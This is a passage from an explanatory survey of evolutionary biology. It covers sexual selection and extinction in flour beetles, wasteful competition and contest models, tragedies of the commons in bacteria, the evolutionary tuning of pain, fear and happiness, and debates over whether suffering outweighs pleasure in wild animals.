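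An experiment on flour beetles had the opposite result. In *Sexual selection protects against extinction*, Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues (2015) kept some populations under strong competition for mates, with 90 males to 10 females or five males to each female. Others had weak or no competition, with 10 males to 90 females or one male to each female. After about seven years, or 50 generations, the researchers repeatedly mated brothers with sisters in each new generation. Inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that a second, working copy of a gene would otherwise hide.

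Families from populations with strong competition lasted 8.9 generations on average, compared with 6.3 for the rest. Eight of the 108 families with a history of strong competition were still producing offspring after 20 generations, while none of the 108 with a history of weak competition produced offspring beyond the tenth.

Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, looked for the mutations themselves by sequencing 84 beetles from six of the same populations, 156 generations into the experiment. On the non-sex chromosomes, beetles from populations with five males per female had fewer variants likely to damage a protein than beetles from monogamous populations, but about the same overall genetic diversity. A population's number of harmful variants was a better predictor than its mating system of how long its families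 had lasted under inbreeding. That comparison covers only six populations, and the researchers sequenced the beetles about a hundred generations after the inbreeding test.

Results from other experiments are mixed. *Sexual selection and environmental change* describes studies in which fruit flies and yellow dung flies reproduced faster once researchers removed sexual selection. But sexual selection helped seed beetles adapt to a new food and bulb mites cope with heat. In *Mating patterns influence vulnerability to the extinction vortex*, monogamous flour beetle populations declined rapidly under repeated environmental and genetic stress.

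The beetle and ostracod results can both be right, because competition between males can remove mutations and waste resources at the same time. The benefit of removing mutations should be greatest in small, inbred populations. The beetle populations were genetically equivalent to 40 breeding adults, and Pointer and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller in large populations with little inbreeding. The beetles also had a steady supply of flour in a laboratory, while the ostracods lived in a changing sea, where the resources used for sperm pumps could have mattered more. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since neither study measured both effects in the same species.

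### Sexual conflict

In sexual conflict, a trait that raises the fitness of one sex lowers that of the other. Males of the flour beetle *Gnatocerus cornutus* have enlarged jaws that females lack. *On weapons allometry and the form of sexual selection* summarizes experiments in which researchers bred males with larger jaws. These males did better in fights and had greater mating success. But their daughters had more masculine bodies and laid fewer eggs, and females that mated with large-jawed males had lower fitness. Females tend to prefer males with smaller jaws but cannot always choose their mates.

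A gene with such effects can spread and leave the whole population worse off. Suppose it gives males 20% more offspring and makes females lay 10% fewer eggs. While the gene is rare and equally common in both sexes, its carriers average 5% more offspring, so it spreads. Once every beetle has it, it no longer gives any male an advantage over another, but every female still lays 10% fewer eggs.

Females may evolve defences, and males may then evolve ways around them. This can also affect population size. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, cite a case in lizards in which harassment by males led to population decline.

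### Tree height and wasteful competition

An arms race is competition in which each side's investment cancels the other's, so both sides invest more but their relative positions do not change. Forest trees compete for light in this way. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and shades them, so selection favours taller trees. But if every tree were half as tall, the forest would receive just as much light, and the trees could put more of their growth into seeds. Rankin and colleagues compare this to an audience in which the front rows stand up, so that everyone behind has to stand too and nobody sees any better.

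Economists use a simple model, named after Gordon Tullock, to calculate how much such a contest costs. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends x and everyone together spends X, its expected gain is

V × x/X − x

Each rival increases its spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. With n equal rivals, this happens when each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of

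V(n − 1)/n

Five rivals for a prize of 100 therefore spend 16 each, or 80 in all. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 20, and so expects to gain 4. If they all agreed to spend 8 each, their chances would be the same and each would expect to gain 12, but any one of them could then gain by spending more.

| Rivals for a prize of 100 | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
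|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

In this model, total spending approaches the value of the prize but never reaches it. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending also stays below the value of the prize in a broad class of contests with several rounds. But according to *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests*, players in laboratory contests often spend more than the model predicts, and sometimes more than the prize is worth.

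Selection can also push spending higher when the rivals make up the whole population, because success then depends on doing better than the others. Suppose one of the five rivals raises its spending from 16 to 17. Its own expected gain falls slightly, from 4 to 3.99, but the others' gains fall further, to 3.75 each, so it comes out ahead. If only relative success matters, spending rises until each rival spends 20 and their combined spending equals the prize. In a large population with many separate contests, most competitors are in other contests and unaffected, so this extra incentive largely disappears.

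Competition is not always wasteful. If one plant shades out another and then produces as many seeds as the two would have produced without competing, the group loses nothing. Spending on competition can also produce something useful. If each unit the five rivals spend also creates a benefit worth 0.25 to someone, the contest wastes 60 instead of 80, and if the benefit is worth more than 1, the contest is a net gain. Tree trunks provide timber for people and nesting places for birds, though neither helps the trees. A research race can produce discoveries that outlast it, and the same might be true of races between AI developers. Whether a contest is worth having therefore depends on what the spending produces and whose resources it uses, and we can't determine either from the winner's success.

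### The tragedy of the commons and evolutionary suicide

The ecologist Garrett Hardin illustrated the "tragedy of the commons" with a pasture that several herders share. Each herder gets the full benefit of adding a cow, but all the herders share the loss of grass, so they keep adding cows until they destroy the pasture. In biology, Rankin and colleagues define the tragedy as a situation in which individuals competing for a resource reduce it and lower the average fitness of the group. The resource can be food, or something the group creates by cooperating or refraining from conflict.

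A tragedy of the commons is called "collapsing" if the resource disappears, and "component" if competition stops before that point. In *Melipona* bees, more females become queens than would be best for the colony, but the colony survives. In the Cape honeybee, workers can stop helping and reproduce for themselves, and when they do, the colony collapses.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, caused a laboratory population of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to collapse. They fed it gelatin, which the bacteria can digest only by releasing enzymes that break it down outside their cells. Any nearby cell can absorb the products. A mutant that does not make the enzymes saves resources and grows faster than the cooperators around it, but it cannot grow on gelatin without those cooperators.

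The bacteria lived in a vessel with fresh food flowing in and used liquid flowing out, so they had to double about every six hours to avoid being washed away. Two populations that started with only cooperators stayed at a stable density for eight days. The researchers then started four populations with 10% cheaters. In three of them, cheaters rose to about 80% and the density fell until instruments could no longer detect the bacteria. In the fourth, cheaters became rarer and a sparse population remained.

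In the earlier example of cooperators and defectors, a baseline of five offspring kept the population going even when nobody cooperated. These bacteria had no such baseline, because without the enzymes they could not feed. The population collapsed once there were too few enzyme producers for growth to keep up with the outflow, which did not require cheaters to replace all of them.

Something similar happens in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, and a small minority become spores that can survive starvation. Some mutants produce few or no spores alone but more than their share when mixed with cooperators. In laboratory experiments, these cheaters have spread rapidly and sometimes driven their populations extinct. In *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024)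 found that the cheaters' advantage usually shrank or vanished if the cheaters, the cooperators or both had grown on scarce food beforehand. The laboratory extinctions therefore show that collapse is possible, but not how often it happens in soil.

Evolutionary suicide is adaptation that destroys the population in which it occurs. The driving Y chromosome that leaves a population without females is one theoretical example. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in real populations. *Approaches to Macroevolution* discusses less direct cases, in which selection favours traits that may raise a species' risk of extinction, such as large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants.

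Many groups avoid collapse. Cooperation is more advantageous when neighbours are relatives, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Some worker bees, ants and wasps eat eggs that other workers lay, which removes the benefit of cheating. Exploitation can also bring diminishing returns. For example, an animal with an enormous territory cannot use all of it. *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons* (Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a social microbe whose groups kept cooperating even when their members were not closely related. A mechanism that prevents errors in development also happened to limit cheating. But the species alive today are a biased sample, because those without such protections are more likely to have died out.

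### Robert Frank on spending for rank

The economist Robert Frank applied this reasoning to people in *The Darwin Economy* (2011). One of his examples is the antlers of bull elk, which help males win fights over females but make it harder to escape wolves among trees. If every bull's antlers were half as large, the same bulls would win and all would be safer. Frank argues that much human spending is similar because its value depends on what others spend. Parents who want a better-than-average school bid up the price of houses near good schools, but however much they all pay, half the children will still go to schools in the bottom half.

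Frank proposed a steeply progressive tax on consumption, and the contest model shows why this could help. If five rivals for a prize of 100 must pay one unit of tax for each unit they spend, each spends 8 instead of 16, and their chances of winning are unchanged. They still pay 80 in total, but 40 of this is now tax, which can fund something useful. Elk have no equivalent, because selection cannot favour smaller antlers in one bull on the condition that other bulls' antlers shrink too.

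One objection is that spending by the rich also pays for progress. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people who buy expensive new goods finance the experiments that later make those goods cheap enough for everyone. If so, a tax on luxury would slow improvements that benefit the poor. The argument is good for early cars and telephones, whose first buyers helped fund better and cheaper versions, but much weaker for bidding wars over a fixed number of houses near a good school.

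People can also choose what to compete over more freely than elk can. Someone with a modest income may care more about being a respected musician or neighbour than about having a large house, so people compete for rank in several different ways. This makes the losses from competition smaller than Frank's examples suggest, but it reduces them less where money determines access to something scarce that nearly everyone wants.

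## How selection sets pain, fear and pleasure

Eating, sex and gaining rank usually feel good, while injury and losing rank usually feel bad. This is the strongest reason to expect fitness and wellbeing to rise and fall together. If pleasure draws animals towards what helped their ancestors reproduce, and pain drives them away from what didn't, an animal with good prospects of leaving descendants should mostly feel well.

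### Feelings as signals

In *The autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), Darwin judged that happiness "decidedly prevails" among creatures that can feel, though he thought this would be very hard to prove. He added that we should expect this from natural selection, because animals that habitually endured extreme suffering would neglect to breed.

People born unable to feel pain show how useful it is. They accumulate damage to their skin and joints and die early, according to *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019). Some of the damage comes from sitting or standing too still, because they don't feel the discomfort that makes other people shift their weight. Too little fear is also dangerous. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people who are unusually resistant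 to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people with average anxiety, partly because they have more accidents.

Unpleasant emotions seem to come in more kinds than pleasant ones. *Emotional disorders in evolutionary perspective* (Nesse, 1998) suggests that this is because most organisms meet only a few kinds of opportunity but many kinds of danger, each of which calls for a different response. But having more kinds of unpleasant emotion doesn't mean an animal spends more time feeling them. That depends partly on how easily each emotion starts.

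### The smoke detector principle

A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast is annoying, but one that misses a fire can be fatal. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies this reasoning to fear, pain, vomiting and other defences. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might come from a predator. Fleeing costs it 200 calories and makes it completely safe. Staying when a predator is there costs it the equivalent of 20,000. If p is the chance that a predator made the noise, fleeing is the better choice on average when

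20,000 × p > 200, or p > 0.01

The table shows what happens over 100 such noises.

| Chance of a predator | Average cost of ignoring all 100 | Cost of fleeing all 100 | False alarms per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 99.5 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 99 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 95 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 |

An animal with the best possible threshold for fleeing therefore runs from any noise with up to a 99% chance of being harmless, and each false alarm is frightening. The overall share of false alarms is lower than 99% because some noises are more clearly dangerous, and sharper senses also reduce it by helping the animal tell a predator's noise from a harmless one.

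The formula includes the calories the animal burns but not its terror. Suppose a planner who cared about the animal's wellbeing added a loss of 300 for each bout of fear. The threshold would rise to 500/20,000, or 2.5%, and the animal would ignore many noises that now frighten it. But an attack hurts, and death ends whatever good life the animal had ahead of it. If the planner therefore raised the loss from an attack to 50,000, the threshold would return to 1%. The principle shows that the unpleasantness of fear has no weight of its own in the threshold that selection sets, but it doesn't prove that animals are more fearful than is good for them.

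Medicine offers some support for the principle. Doctors routinely block pain, fever, coughing and anxiety with drugs, usually without harm, which suggests that many of these responses weren't needed when they occurred. But Nesse also attributes the drugs' safety to the body's overlapping defences and to modern surroundings, which are less dangerous than those in which the defences evolved. Suppressing a cough after surgery can still lead to pneumonia, and patients with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster.

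A more serious limitation is that the formula covers a single decision, while real animals decide repeatedly. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must build up its energy reserves before it can breed. It gains energy by foraging, loses energy by fleeing, and can die from predation or starvation. In this model, animals should flee less readily where predators are more common, contrary to the simple theory, because an animal that runs from every noise will starve, and fleeing only postpones the risk of foraging. When the model includes deaths from other causes, such as disease, animals become more cautious as predators go from rare to fairly common, then bolder as predators become very common.

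So we can't assume that animals in more dangerous places are more easily frightened. But false alarms are common in the model. In one case, where the background chance of a predator is 10% and the animal has half the reserves it needs to breed, the best policy is to flee whenever the chance of a predator exceeds about 5%. About seven in ten flights are then false alarms.

### Why satisfaction fades

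Pleasure also has to guide choices under constraints. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2007), models happiness as a measuring instrument with two limits. Happiness has a minimum and a maximum because a brain is finite, and people can't rank two options if the happiness they expect from each is too similar.

Suppose a forager is choosing between two trees that yield 10 and 9 fruits a day on average, with luck varying each tree's daily yield by a standard deviation of 2. Happiness runs from 0 to 1, and the forager notices only differences greater than 0.05. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, the trees would give average happiness of 0.10 and 0.09, and the forager couldn't tell which was better. If happiness were instead 1 on days with at least 10 fruits and 0 on other days, the better tree would bring happiness on 50%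 of days and the worse one on 31%, and the forager would easily notice the difference of 0.19.

Rayo and Becker prove that a sharp step of this kind is the best scale in their model. As the smallest difference the forager can notice approaches zero, the best place for the step approaches the output the forager can expect from the best available action. If extreme emotions strain the body, the step becomes a smoother S-shaped curve.

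The step has to move when circumstances change. In a richer valley where the trees yield 50 and 49 fruits, a step at 10 would make the forager happy every day at either tree, so happiness would no longer help it choose between them. The best step is now at 50. The forager gathers five times as much fruit as before but is still happy on only half the days.

Where the step should be depends on what best predicts the next harvest. If good and bad conditions persist, the best predictor is the forager's own last harvest, so people get used to what they have. If the weather affects everyone equally, it is the average harvest of the neighbours, so people compare themselves with others. When both are true, the reference point is

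own last harvest + (neighbours' average now − neighbours' average last time)

The forager's happiness then depends on whether their harvest has grown more than their neighbours', so a neighbour who has always been richer should bother people less than one who has just overtaken them.

The model explains why fading satisfaction could be useful, but it assumes that selection among hunter-gatherers had enough time to produce the best scale. It also doesn't determine whether the level to which people return is pleasant, because only differences in happiness affect choices. Adding the same amount to every feeling would leave the forager's behaviour unchanged.

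### How fully people adapt

Psychologists proposed in the 1970s that people return to their usual level of happiness after almost any change, an idea known as the hedonic treadmill. The best-known evidence was a 1978 comparison of lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a control group. The winners were only slightly happier than the controls, and the accident victims were less unhappy than one might expect. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) points out that the samples were small, the winnings were mostly modest and the researchers questioned people only once, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting.

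Later studies followed the same people for years. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty waves of a German survey and could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. They found little adaptation to continuing unemployment among men. Their results don't establish that adaptation to the other events was complete, and a meta-analysis cited in *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* found that wellbeing stayed lower after divorce and the death of a spouse, while the gains from marriage and childbirth faded. Recovery from a spouse's death takes about seven years and may be incomplete, according to *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*.

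Marriage may be a misleading test, because many couples live together for years before the wedding and are already happier by then. Replication Index instead compared Germans by whether they had a partner. Those with a partner throughout an eight-year period rated their lives at 7.27 out of 10, compared with 6.70 for those who had none. People who were single at the start but had a partner at both later surveys averaged 7.30. Happier people may find partners more easily, which would exaggerate the benefit. But *Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025), which modeled changes within the same person using data on 40,121 Germans, also found a positive effect of new partners.

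Disability often has a lasting effect on life satisfaction too. In two large surveys, life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount after people became disabled and recovered little, though many participants were older people whose health was still declining. In another study, people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who acquired one later, and the number of years since onset made little difference.

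The clearest case of satisfaction fading comes from a randomized trial in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, in which very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. They became and remained more satisfied with their housing. Their satisfaction with their quality of life rose too, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. The families may have stopped thinking about their houses when they judged their lives as a whole, so the houses could still have spared them discomfort that the survey question about quality of life didn't measure.

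People therefore don't always adapt completely to lasting changes. In Rayo and Becker's examples, average happiness returns to the same level after every such change, which doesn't fit the evidence on partnership or disability. Lasting unhappiness from unemployment fits the model more easily. The reference point is what a person could achieve with the best available action, so someone who could find work but hasn't would stay dissatisfied. This doesn't explain lasting unhappiness after an injury that nothing can reverse.

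### Pain that no longer helps

Bodies can switch pain off when that helps survival. Endorphins, the body's own opioids, dull pain in severe danger, when an injured animal has to keep moving. Afterwards the injured area becomes more sensitive, which discourages movement and gives the injury time to heal.

This sensitivity can outlast the injury. Repeated pain can lower the pain threshold, which makes further pain more likely. Nesse and Schulkin speculate that selection has produced safeguards against this loop and that some chronic pain results when those safeguards fail. In the United States, 10% of people report chronic severe back pain. Long-lasting pain probably reduces fitness, so selection should act against it to some extent, but a safeguard that also weakened useful pain could reduce fitness more. Modern inactivity or painkiller use may add to the problem, but it is hard to say how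 much without good data on chronic pain in hunter-gatherers.

Selection has even less effect on pain that comes when an animal can no longer reproduce. Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, imagines a gene that tranquillizes gazelles just before a killing bite. The gene would spare them a terrible death, but it would spread only if that made it more likely to be passed on. If every bitten gazelle dies, the gene doesn't change how many offspring they have, and if the tranquillizer takes even a little energy to produce, selection will tend to remove the gene. But if pain makes one bitten gazelle in a hundred struggle hard enough to escape, selection can favour the pain, even though the other 99 die feeling it.

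Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that violent deaths were usually painless. In *Darwinism*, he cited people who had survived attacks by lions and tigers and reported little or no pain. One was the explorer David Livingstone, whom a lion seized by the shoulder. This is evidence that pain relief can occur during an attack, and endorphins offer a plausible explanation. A response that evolved because it helped some animals escape could also reduce the pain of those that don't. But Wallace's witnesses were all survivors. He also limited his claim to deaths that are not too prolonged, and starvation and disease usually kill much more slowly than predators do.

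### When feeling good raises fitness

Good moods may increase fitness as well as reflect it. In a passage that Nesse and Schulkin quote, Darwin observed that long-continued pain "causes depression and lessens the power of action". He thought pleasure could last without this effect. If so, pain would suit sudden threats, and pleasure would suit activities that take up much of the day, such as feeding and caring for young. Many animals also play and explore when they are safe and well fed. If they enjoy it, selection has favoured pleasures beyond relief from hunger or danger.

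Low mood can also be useful, because it can lead an animal to abandon a hopeless effort, avoid a fight it would lose or save energy during an infection. Nesse and Ellsworth (2009) argue more generally in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders* that negative emotions are useful in situations that decrease fitness. On this account, selection favours feeling good in good circumstances and bad in bad ones, so an animal's wellbeing depends heavily on how often it meets each kind.

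As Darwin pointed out, an animal can suffer only so much and still leave descendants. The limit is loose, because an animal can be anxious or in pain for much of its life and still breed. It also doesn't apply to animals that die before they are old enough to breed, which matters for any estimate of the overall balance of suffering and pleasure in nature.

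## How much suffering there is in nature

Most animals die before they are old enough to breed, so the balance of suffering and pleasure in nature depends heavily on what their short lives are like.

In an 1856 letter that Horta (2015) quotes, Darwin imagined what a "devil's chaplain" might write about the "horribly cruel works of nature". In his letter about parasitic wasps four years later, he added the example of a cat playing with mice. Yet in his autobiography he judged that happiness prevails. Richard Dawkins wrote in *River Out of Eden* (1995) that the suffering in nature each year is "beyond all decent contemplation", a passage Brian Tomasik quotes at the start of his essay *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009). But Dawkins was writing about total suffering, and nature could contain even more pleasure.

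In the same year, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science to study this balance in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). He defined welfare as enjoyment minus suffering and asked which species are capable of it, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how people could increase it. According to Reducing Suffering's *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, Ng considers this paper more important for reducing suffering than all his work in economics. Veit and Browning support the proposal in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals* (2021), but they think researchers could extend existing animal welfare science instead of founding a new discipline.

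### The argument from numbers of offspring

In a population of constant size, each pair has on average two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair produces 1,000 young, the other 998 die before breeding, most of them early in life. If each of those lives counts as −1, the two survivors' lives must be worth more than 499 each for the total to be positive. This threshold is 4 for a pair with 10 young and 9,999 for a pair with 20,000. Ng lists 4–6 eggs per clutch for starlings, 6,000–20,000 per brood for bullfrogs and 2 million per spawning for a scallop. He found it "difficult to imagine a positive welfare" for an animal that starves, gets eaten or never manages to mate.

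The −1 is based on the assumption that the young can feel something when they die. If only one in ten can, each survivor's life needs to be worth only about 50. It is also based on the assumption that the young have little pleasure before they die.

The length and intensity of dying can change the result. Suppose each death takes a minute and each survivor lives for a year, which is about 526,000 minutes. For pleasure to outweigh suffering, the survivors' average pleasure then needs to be only about a thousandth as intense as the pain of dying. If each death takes a day, their average pleasure has to be more intense than that pain. The calculation also assumes that pleasure and suffering fit on one scale, and that one animal's pleasure can make up for another's pain.

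### Ng's proof and its correction

Ng also offered a proof that suffering must predominate, which didn't require estimates of any of these quantities. He assumed that feelings cost the body resources such as energy, and that selection produces the strongest incentive for a given cost. Animals that succeed in breeding feel enjoyment, those that fail suffer, and there are n failures for each success. Let f(c) be the amount of feeling that a cost of c produces, with the same curve for enjoyment and suffering. If a successful animal spends e on enjoyment and a failing one spends s on suffering, selection in Ng's model maximizes the contrast between success and failure:

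f(e) + f(s), with e + ns held constant

The cost s counts n times because n animals pay it. At the maximum, one more unit of cost buys n times as much extra suffering in a failing animal as extra enjoyment in a successful one:

f′(s) = n f′(e)

Ng assumed diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of resources put into feeling adds less feeling than the one before. This implies that s is smaller than e, so each failing animal suffers less than a successful one enjoys. But there are n failures for every success, and Ng concluded from a diagram that their combined suffering must still exceed the successful animal's enjoyment. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

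Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* that the conclusion doesn't follow. Diminishing returns guarantee that each failing animal suffers less than the successful animal enjoys, but they don't determine how much less. If the curve is nearly straight, s has to be tiny compared with e. For example, let f(c) = c^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Each failing animal's suffering is then the successful animal's enjoyment divided by n^(a/(1 − a)). The table shows this suffering for eight failures per success, if the successful animal's enjoyment is 1.

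| Feeling produced by a cost of c | Suffering of each failing animal | Combined suffering of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| c^(1/4) | 1/2 | 4 |
| c^(1/2) | 1/8 | 1 |
| c^(3/4) | 1/512 | 1/64 |

All three curves have diminishing returns, but suffering predominates only with the first.

The corrected condition comes from combining two formulas. Suffering predominates if n f(s) > f(e), and replacing n with f′(s)/f′(e) turns this into

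f(s) f′(s) > f(e) f′(e)

Each side is half the slope of the squared curve, f². Since s is smaller than e, the inequality holds if f² also has diminishing returns, which is a stronger requirement than Ng's original one.

Nobody knows the shape of the real curve. Groff and Ng tried a logarithmic one, because people perceive many differences on a roughly logarithmic scale. With that curve, either suffering or enjoyment can still predominate, and the balance shifts towards suffering as animals devote more resources to feeling. Groff and Ng withdrew the original conclusion and recommended agnosticism. In a blog post, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (Freitas-Groff, 2019), Groff added that both models are likely to be deeply flawed and that suffering "may very well dominate enjoyment in nature".

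The correction has encouraged the more hopeful argument that animals almost certain to die young should suffer less when they do. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* replies that this depends on how useful pain is to the survivors. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and gains little from learning to protect its legs. A baby sea turtle will probably die soon too, but if it survives, it may need its limbs for another 50 to 80 years. Only survivors breed, so selection can favour strong pain in hatchlings even if birds eat most of them. Hunger is another exception, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. These objections weaken the hopeful argument but don't fix the error in Ng's proof.

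Even with better models, we would still have to decide how to weigh good experiences against bad ones. In comments on Groff's post, Magnus Vinding pointed out that "suffering predominates" can be a claim about amounts or about value. Someone could accept that nature contains more pleasure than suffering and still think the suffering is worse than the pleasure is good. Others refuse to add up feelings across individuals. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, quote Stevan Harnad's remark that "my orgasms cannot be traded off against others' agony". They note that much research on animal welfare and human happiness depends on such sums, but they don't defend the practice.

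### Long lives and short deaths

Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argues that suffering in nature far outweighs happiness, and uses Atlantic cod as an illustration. He assumes that a cod lays 2 million eggs at a time, that each egg has a 10% chance of becoming a young fish, that young cod have a 10% chance of being sentient, and that each one suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering is 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, per spawning. For the roughly one million cod in the Gulf of Maine, Horta calculates more than 6,300 years of suffering each time they breed, although he treats every adult as an egg-laying female.

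Horta's calculation doesn't include the pleasure of the survivors, which Browning and Veit add. Two adult cod live for about 16 years, or 5,840 days, each. Let dying be as bad as possible, at 100 on a scale of 100, and adult life barely positive, at 0.1. The adults' pleasure is 2 × 5,840 × 0.1, or 1,168, and the suffering of the young is 2.3 × 100, or about 230. Pleasure therefore exceeds suffering about five times over. (Browning and Veit say more than eight times, but their numbers don't support this.)

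The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Browning and Veit compare the adults' whole lives with a single spawning, but cod can breed in many years. Suffering outweighs happiness if the female lays 2 million eggs in each of six years, or if each death takes a minute instead of ten seconds. The 10% chance of sentience also makes the average misleading. If young cod are either all sentient or all not, there is a 90% chance that they don't suffer at all and a 10% chance that each spawning causes 23 days of suffering.

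The two sides also disagree about how bad dying is. Tomasik would give up several years of his own life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. He cites a description of a lioness that takes five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra. Browning and Veit reply that predators usually kill quickly, since their prey might otherwise escape, and that the body's own opioids can dull pain, as they do in rats exposed to cats. Tomasik accepts that opioids may help some animals, but points to others that scream and struggle while a predator kills them. Deaths from hunger and disease are harder to dismiss because they can take days or weeks. Browning and Veit expect these slower deaths to be less intense, but offer no measurements.

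There is some evidence about fear between attacks. Mice exposed to a cat still had memory problems almost four weeks later, according to a study that Tomasik cites. Browning and Veit warn that animals in such experiments can't escape, unlike most wild animals. They also argue that selection should limit constant stress because it weakens the immune system, and that wild animals can be watchful without being afraid.

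Browning and Veit think pessimists overlook many ordinary pleasures, such as eating when hungry, curling up in a warm den, playing, mating and exploring. Birds' brains release opioids when they sing, which suggests they enjoy it. Simply being alive may also feel mildly pleasant, because an animal that enjoys its life has more reason to protect it. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* uses similar reasoning to reach a gloomier conclusion. There are more ways for an animal's body to be in the wrong state than in the right one, so discomfort should be common. And selection would remove constant bliss more readily than chronic pain, because a blissful animal would neglect to feed itself.

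These arguments are about what selection should have produced, and they can't replace measurements of how animals feel. A review that Rethink Priorities quotes found that animal welfare scientists have concentrated on bad experiences and done very little work on happiness, so the existing measurements are lopsided.

### Which animals can feel

Tomasik's case rests mainly on small animals. He cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ insects and thinks there may be about as many copepods (tiny crustaceans). Many adult insects live for only a few weeks, so they have little time for pleasures that could make up for a painful death. Tomasik doesn't claim to know that insects suffer, but he argues that even a small probability, multiplied by so many animals, gives a very large expected amount of suffering. He concedes that this amount would be smaller if animals with less nervous tissue feel less intensely.

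The evidence for sentience is stronger in fish than in insects. *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* reports growing recognition that all vertebrates are sentient. Fish are therefore especially important to the argument from offspring numbers, because many lay thousands or millions of eggs. *Felt unpleasantness* (2021) treats arthropods, which include insects, spiders and crustaceans, as a problem case because they may not feel pain, or may feel it through different mechanisms from vertebrates. Some praying mantises reportedly keep feeding or mating despite severe injuries, but the reports are mostly anecdotal, and the insects might be suppressing pain rather than lacking it.

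Behaviour can also lead us to underestimate sentience. A goose that has begun to roll an egg back to its nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away, which some biologists interpret as a sign of mindless programming. Ng noticed that he sometimes pushed in the choke of his car just after checking that it was already in, and argued that if such behaviour ruled out sentience, he wouldn't be sentient either. He suggested looking for flexible behaviour that genes haven't fixed in advance, but this is hard to establish in fish and insects.

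Even in a sentient species, the young may die before they become sentient. Tomasik cites a European Food Safety Authority report that recommends protecting fish and amphibians once they can feed themselves. Young striped bass start feeding a few days after hatching. Chicks respond to touch, sound and light three or four days before they hatch, whereas mammals, according to the report, are unlikely to be conscious until they are born and breathing. On this evidence, many of the eggs in Ng's table should not be counted as suffering, but a fish that dies a week after hatching might suffer.

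Browning and Veit suggest that larvae with undeveloped brains and sense organs may feel only dimly. If luck largely determines which larvae survive, the ability to suffer would barely help them, and a brain capable of it would use a lot of resources. This is plausible for animals that drift helplessly, but less so for those whose behaviour affects whether they escape. A skink (a kind of lizard), for example, can hatch within seconds when something disturbs its egg, and sprint away.

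### Why selection does not improve the balance

Selection did not set the balance of suffering and pleasure, whatever it is, for the animals' benefit. Ng illustrated this with invented numbers. Each adult of one type has ten offspring, of which three survive to breed, and each adult of another type has five, of which two survive. If a survivor's life counts as +2 and an early death as −1, the total welfare of an adult's offspring is (3 × 2) − 7 = −1 for the first type and (2 × 2) − 3 = +1 for the second. But the first type triples every generation while the second doubles. If they start in equal numbers, the first type makes up more than 98% of the population after ten generations.

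Now suppose the optimists are right and even the short lives are pleasant, worth +1 each. The totals become 13 for the larger brood and 7 for the smaller one, so the type that spreads is now also the better one for the animals. It spreads at the same rate as before, because that rate depends only on how many offspring survive. Horta writes that "reproductive strategies are not selected for maximizing happiness." In Groff and Ng's model, suffering does become milder as failure becomes more common, but only because suffering uses up resources.

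Ng hoped people might eventually reduce animal suffering by lowering birth rates, though he thought it far too risky to attempt with present knowledge. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that keeping populations below the maximum their habitat can support could also improve welfare. In Ng's example, selection would work against lower birth rates, since animals that still had ten offspring would leave more survivors than those with five.

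## What breeders select, and selection on groups

In artificial selection, people decide which animals reproduce. A breeder can keep a line with small litters or stop the most fertile male from mating, so traits that natural selection would remove can spread. Once the breeder has chosen the parents, inheritance works as it does in the wild.

### The breeder's equation and correlated traits

Breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a short formula:

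R = h²S
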